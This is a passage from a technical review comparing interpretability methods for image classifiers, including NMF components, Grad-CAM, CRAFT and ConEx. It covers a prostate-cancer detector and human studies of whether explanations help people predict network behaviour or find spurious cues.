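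Most of the follow-up work is on language models, so it doesn't test the claims about image networks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, found neurons to be sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026), arguing the other side in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons 23 models needed per token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about 20 times as many as the smallest.

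Earlier work on InceptionV1 supports decomposition. Gorton (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024) applied SAEs to the early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in individual neurons. The SAEs also split some mixed neurons into more specific features. Cammarata's explanation mainly concerns late layers, so it doesn't directly account for these results. That explanation and the case for decomposition could both be partly right, because a combination of readable neurons can represent a curve at an angle that no single neuron detects.

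The dispute matters less when the goal is to explain an existing network. Cammarata agrees that the original InceptionV1 architecture produces messy late layers, and retraining with a better architecture gives a different network. A layer might have 2,048 channels, so even if every one were readable, a decomposition could still summarise how they work together. A channel that detects V shapes, for example, can't distinguish a cat from a car on its own. It makes sense to look at the individual channels first and use them as a baseline that the components should improve on.

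### Reading meaning into the top-ranked images

People usually name a channel or component by looking at the images that activate it most, which can make it seem more specific than it is. In the example, water accounts for half of channel 2's total activation, but "beak" seems like the obvious name because the two cells with the highest activation are both beaks. How specific a neuron seems can depend on how many weak activations the rater includes, as Cammarata also notes.

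People can also easily find a theme where none exists. Suppose someone looks at nine random photographs and considers 20 unrelated features, such as sky or grass, each present in half of all photographs. A given feature has a 9% chance of appearing in at least seven of the nine, but there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 features will.

Researchers can guard against this by showing the person naming the component images from the whole range of activations, including weak ones. They can mix in top-ranked images from an untrained network without saying which are which. The person then writes down a name, and someone else uses it to predict which new images will activate the component. If those predictions are no better than chance, the name is wrong, however well it fits the original nine images.

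## Running both kinds of explanation on the same network

Researchers usually test heat maps against other heat maps, and components against other components. Saini and Papalexakis compared heat maps with components, but only by eye. More recent studies have measured both on the same network, or shown them to people and checked what those people learned.

### NMF and Grad-CAM on a prostate-cancer detector

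*Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (Bajger, Obdržálek et al., 2025) applies both methods to a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides of biopsies. The slides are too large to process whole, so the network processes tiles 512 pixels wide and predicts whether the central area of each contains cancer. It has the convolutional layers of VGG-16, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only each channel's highest activation in the tile, and one linear layer.

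The researchers factorised the last convolutional layer's activations on 37,332 tiles from 24 slides, using a matrix with one row per position. Neighbouring tiles overlap, so the same spot of tissue has several channel vectors. They dropped the outer two cells of each grid, which are less reliable, and averaged the remaining vectors for each spot to get one continuous map per slide. A pathologist compared versions with four, six and eight components and found that using fewer merged related patterns, while using more refined them. The table gives the pathologist's descriptions of the six-component version and Bajger and colleagues' measurements.

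| Component | Description | Regression coefficient | Correlation with Grad-CAM (predicted cancer) | Correlation with Grad-CAM (predicted benign) | Overlap with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bundled fibres with sparse, elongated nuclei | −0.013 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Chains of densely packed nuclei | 0.240 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Like 1, mainly sparse tissue | −0.068 | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
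| 4 | Small round or half-round holes, as in carcinoma | 0.462 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Like 2 | 0.368 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Tissue edges | −0.244 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The coefficients come from a logistic regression that predicts the network's yes-or-no answer from the total strength of each component in a tile. It matched the network on 98.4% of 10,000 tiles. About 84% of those tiles were negative, so always answering "no" would have scored roughly 84%. The regression also found 93.7% of the tiles that the network called cancerous, which is a more informative figure.

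Grad-CAM merges components 2, 4 and 5 into one map of "cancer", although the pathologist could tell packed nuclei from small holes. The map almost entirely leaves out the other three components. Component 6 has a clearly negative coefficient and component 1's is near zero, but both are blank on the heat map after ReLU.

The component descriptions also show that component 2 marks carcinoma in slides with tumours, but marks normal epithelium, the tissue that lines healthy glands, in slides without them. Its presence still predicts a positive answer. A pathologist could therefore use the descriptions, but not the heat map, as a reason to check whether the network's false alarms occur where healthy epithelium is dense.

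### Why the two analyses agree

Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. With global max pooling, the gradient for channel k is the channel's weight wₖ at the position of its maximum and 0 everywhere else, so the average over Z positions is wₖ/Z. Since A ≈ UV, the Grad-CAM map before ReLU is

Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Aₖ(p) ≈ (1/Z) Σᵣ uᵣ(p) (vᵣ · w),

where uᵣ(p) is the strength of component r at position p and vᵣ its channel weights. The heat map is therefore close to a weighted sum of the component maps, with the same weights in every tile. A high correlation between the two is not independent evidence that a component matters. On the other hand, calculating vᵣ · w would show which components Grad-CAM adds and which it subtracts, without fitting a regression.

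Bajger and colleagues interpret the low overlaps as a sign that the components provide finer information. Splitting a map does lower the overlap of each part. Three equal components that together covered the map exactly would each score 0.33. But splitting can't explain the whole gap, because if each cell belongs to only one component, the overlap of the three combined can't exceed the sum of their separate overlaps, 0.53. Some of the mismatch may arise because the measure counts any positive value, however faint, as part of a region.

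Neither analysis tests what the output depends on. Suppose the bird network from the three-image example used max pooling. In image 1, channels 1 and 2 reach their maxima of 4 and 2 on the beak, so the bird score is 6. Grad-CAM still gives 1.5 on the beak and 0.25 on each water cell, although removing the water would leave the score at 6. HiResCAM would give 6 on the beak and 0 on the water. In the prostate network, a pattern could likewise appear in both its component map and the Grad-CAM map without affecting the prediction. Bajger and colleagues mention that HiResCAM gave results similar to Grad-CAM's, but report no figures for it.

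The regression shows that the components predict the network's outputs, but not that the network relies on them. For example, the negative coefficient for tissue edges could mean that the network treats edges as evidence against cancer, or only that tiles at an edge contain less tissue. Ablating component 6 would help distinguish these explanations. The coefficients' sizes are also hard to compare, because NMF does not fix the scale of each component and components 2, 4 and 5 tend to occur together.

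The evidence is also limited to one network, and only one pathologist named the components. The researchers evaluated the factorisation on 87 slides, including the 24 used to compute it, and mention no separate test tiles for the regression. I trust the division into cancer-related and other components more than any single name or coefficient.

### Grad-CAM and CRAFT on 90 trained networks

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, asked whether explanations improve as networks become more accurate or more elaborate. They trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on sets of 80 ImageNet classes. For three of these sets, they selected ten checkpoints (weights saved at different stages of training) per architecture. This gave 90 networks with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT,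 which combines NMF with Sobol indices, to the last convolutional layer of each.

| Property | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Importance against change in output: no trend with accuracy | Same measure: no trend. Effect of removing important components: grew with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, stayed low in VGG16 |
| Dependence on trained weights | Scores at or near zero throughout | Worsened with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, no trend in VGG16 |
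| Stability when the image changes slightly | Worsened with accuracy, most in VGG16 and least in ConvNeXt | Much better overall. VGG16 most stable, ConvNeXt least |
| Simplicity | Maps became more concentrated with accuracy, mainly in VGG16 | Complex throughout, hardly any change |

Göller and colleagues' summary does not match these results. They write in the abstract that, during training, the explanations for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt became less sensitive to small changes, but in their measurements Grad-CAM became more sensitive for ResNet-50, as did CRAFT for ConvNeXt. They also list improved dependence on the trained weights as a finding, although it got worse for CRAFT and they consider the randomisation scores for Grad-CAM unusable.

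The table can't show which method is better, because most rows measure something different for each method. "Simplicity" counts features in a Grad-CAM map but components in a CRAFT explanation, so for image 1, an explanation with two components is not necessarily simpler than a map with three bright cells. Some of the faithfulness tests for CRAFT remove components, while the test for Grad-CAM removes parts of the image.

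The researchers tested both methods on the same two stability measures. CRAFT did better because they combined the heat maps of several components into one, which they acknowledge smooths out small changes.

Comparing architectures within one method is more reasonable, though the networks differ in more than sophistication. With images 512 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer normally has a 32 × 32 grid in VGG16 and a 16 × 16 grid in the other two, so smaller cells may partly explain why VGG16's maps were more concentrated. Grad-CAM at this layer also accounts exactly for the score in a standard ResNet-50, but not in VGG16. CRAFT's results are harder to compare because ConvNeXt's activations can be negative, and the paper does not explain how they were prepared for NMF.

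### Turning concepts back into one heat map

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same kind of output. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine many concepts into a single heat map and run the usual insertion and deletion tests on it. Their method does not use a factorisation by default:

1. A language model lists visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in the images. The method keeps attributes found in at least 15% of the class's images, and also requires the concepts to cover enough of the labelled object.
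2. For each attribute, average the activations of 100 segments that show it, and subtract the average for 100 segments that show other attributes. The result is a direction in the layer.
3. Use this direction to weight the feature maps, and multiply the resulting map by relevance scores from LRP.
4. Blank out the region where the concept is strong and measure the relative fall in the class probability. Use this fall as the concept's weight, and add up the weighted maps.

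The researchers also tried the method with Grad-CAM in place of LRP, and with directions from Zhang and colleagues' NMF method. The results below are areas, in per cent, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Heat map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM alone | 54.9 | 12.7 |
| ConEx with Grad-CAM | 58.7 | 8.9 |
| ConEx with NMF directions | 57.9 | 9.8 |
| ConEx | 59.2 | 8.3 |

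Adding concepts improved the Grad-CAM maps, and NMF directions did nearly as well as language-based ones. But step 4 is very close to a deletion test, so the method partly selects its maps by the measure later used to evaluate them. A useful control would be to apply the same weighting to random regions of similar size.

If a network relies on a spurious cue, a faithful map should include it, but Elisha and colleagues take the good scores as evidence that their maps exclude spurious correlations. The coverage rule in step 1 favours concepts on the object, so the method might never list "water" for a bird classifier that uses it.

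### Can people predict what the network will do?

These tests leave out the person who has to use the explanation. But in their original work, Selvaraju and colleagues reported that a sharper variant of Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. This is an easier test than asking users to predict a network's answers.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set up such a test with 1,150 online participants. Each person studied five images with the network's answers and one type of explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. There were three tasks:

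- huskies and wolves, where the network relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass;
- leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't separate by shape;
- kit foxes and red foxes, where half of the network's answers were wrong.

One group received no explanations, and a control group received maps of visually striking areas, calculated without the network. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test with CRAFT and with ACE, the older segment-based method. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

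| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, components only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, components and their maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

For huskies and wolves, the list of components helped about as much as Grad-CAM. Showing both the components and where they occurred helped most, which is the best evidence that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. For the leaves, the better methods differed by only a few percentage points, and Grad-CAM's gain over no explanation was not statistically significant in the original study.

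The figures for Grad-CAM and the group without explanations are identical in both papers, so Fel and colleagues reused the earlier results instead of randomly assigning new participants to CRAFT or Grad-CAM. This weakens the comparison, as does the small size of the original groups, which had only about 30 people each. A 12-point difference on the first task is probably real, but a 3-point difference on the leaves could easily be due to chance.

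None of the explanations helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. They found that heat maps were least useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. CRAFT is meant to show what the network detected as well as where, but its users did no better, perhaps because its example crops of the two foxes also looked too similar.

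Deletion scores were a poor guide to which maps would help. In the two tasks where explanations were useful, some of the maps with the best scores were among the least useful. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) similarly reports that a map's overlap with objects correlated poorly with how well people and a network performed together. When people in its ImageNet test judged whether a predicted label was right, three similar training images helped them more than any of the heat maps did.

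It is easier to show that people can recognise components. Fel and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among five crops. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 other participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, and the participants were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. Neither test measures whether people learned anything about the network's decisions.

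### Spotting a spurious cue

People do better when they know which cue to look for. Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected a prediction. A separate group of 25 people used each of the five explanation methods. Concept relevance propagation showed the most relevant channels, each with a heat map and example images.

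| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Participants shown Grad-CAM said the network had relied on the border in almost half the cases where it had ignored it. Those shown integrated gradients did no better than guessing, yet reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants rated concept relevance propagation as the least clear, so choosing an explanation by user preference would have led to the wrong choice. Concept relevance propagation explains individual channels rather than factorised components, so the result supports combining patterns with locations more than it supports NMF in particular.

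In practice, the cue is often unknown. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue that the researchers had added to the training images. Only one group of participants knew that such cues were possible.

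The explanations were TCAV scores, influential training images, or heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. For classifiers with a spurious cue, people who had not been warned gave a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

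TCAV can test a cue only if someone has listed it as a concept. In the researchers' own measurements, it missed a blurred background even when it was listed. The heat maps, by contrast, often highlighted a tag on X-rays of hands even when the network did not use it, so a highlighted tag needs a follow-up test with the tag removed.

A factorisation does not need a list of cues, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test one. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) came closer to doing so in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, and their results were discouraging. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differed in leg position. The network also relied on the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of the blocks that made up their bodies. Participants had to decide which of five attributes mattered to the network.

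One group saw components from a matrix factorisation, and another saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step to change the network's output. The third saw only 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's score. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained.

| What people saw | All attributes | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
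| Sorted images | 81% | 86% | 59% | 96% |
| Counterfactuals | 85% | 100% | 82% | 79% |
| Components | 32% | 46% | 32% | 19% |

Random answers would have scored 50%, so the components misled people. Participants expected a relevant feature to have its own highlighted area, but the maps usually covered the whole animal, and its colour, shape and legs occupy the same pixels. One participant noted that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation was relevant.

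Sixt and colleagues' version was also weaker than the methods described earlier. They used a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint because the network's activations included negative values, and this lets components mix patterns more easily. The components they showed had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the output, and participants received no importance scores. The study did not include Grad-CAM, but a heat map would have the same problem with overlapping attributes.

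This may explain why CRAFT did well with huskies and wolves. Snow fills its own region of the image, so both a component and a heat map can mark it. Colour and shape share a region, so example crops help to separate them only if one varies while the other stays fixed. A better test for such cues is to change one attribute at a time and measure the score.

### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start by sorting images by score, which takes almost no effort and did better than components in the only study here that compared the two. The table covers what to try next.

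| Question | Suitable method | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the evidence for a class in this image? | Grad-CAM before average pooling and one linear layer; HiResCAM before one fully connected layer | One forward and one backward pass | The grid is too coarse, or ReLU hides evidence against the class |
| Where is it, if the network has a more complex ending? | Several heat maps compared by deletion and insertion, including RISE | Thousands of runs per image for RISE | The ranking changes with the replacement for removed pixels |
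| Does the network use a cue I already suspect? | Add or remove the cue and compare scores; TCAV if editing is impractical | A set of edited images or labelled examples | The edit changes something else, or the concept is mixed with a correlated one |
| Is there a cue nobody has suspected? | SpRAy for cues in a fixed place; NMF for cues that move | A heat map or stored activations for each image, plus time to inspect the groups | The sample lacks the cue, or nobody recognises it |
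| Which patterns recur across images? | NMF with one row per position | One run per image, several factorisations and someone to name the components | Components merge, split or change with the seed |
| Do patterns keep to fixed positions? | CP or non-negative Tucker decomposition | Several random starts, often slower than NMF | A moving object splits into many components |
| Which patterns does the output depend on? | Strength times weight at the last layer; ablation or Sobol indices earlier | One partial run per removal, many more for Sobol indices | Removing one pattern has no effect because another replaces it |
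| Why did the network confuse two similar classes? | A heat map for the difference between their scores, with components from both classes | Both analyses, including misclassified images | The marked regions and example crops look alike |
| Does the explanation help its users? | Have people predict answers for new images, with a group that sees no explanation | About $50 per method and task in Colin and colleagues' test; Sixt and colleagues estimate £1,400 for one method and a baseline | The task tests recognition or preference instead of understanding |
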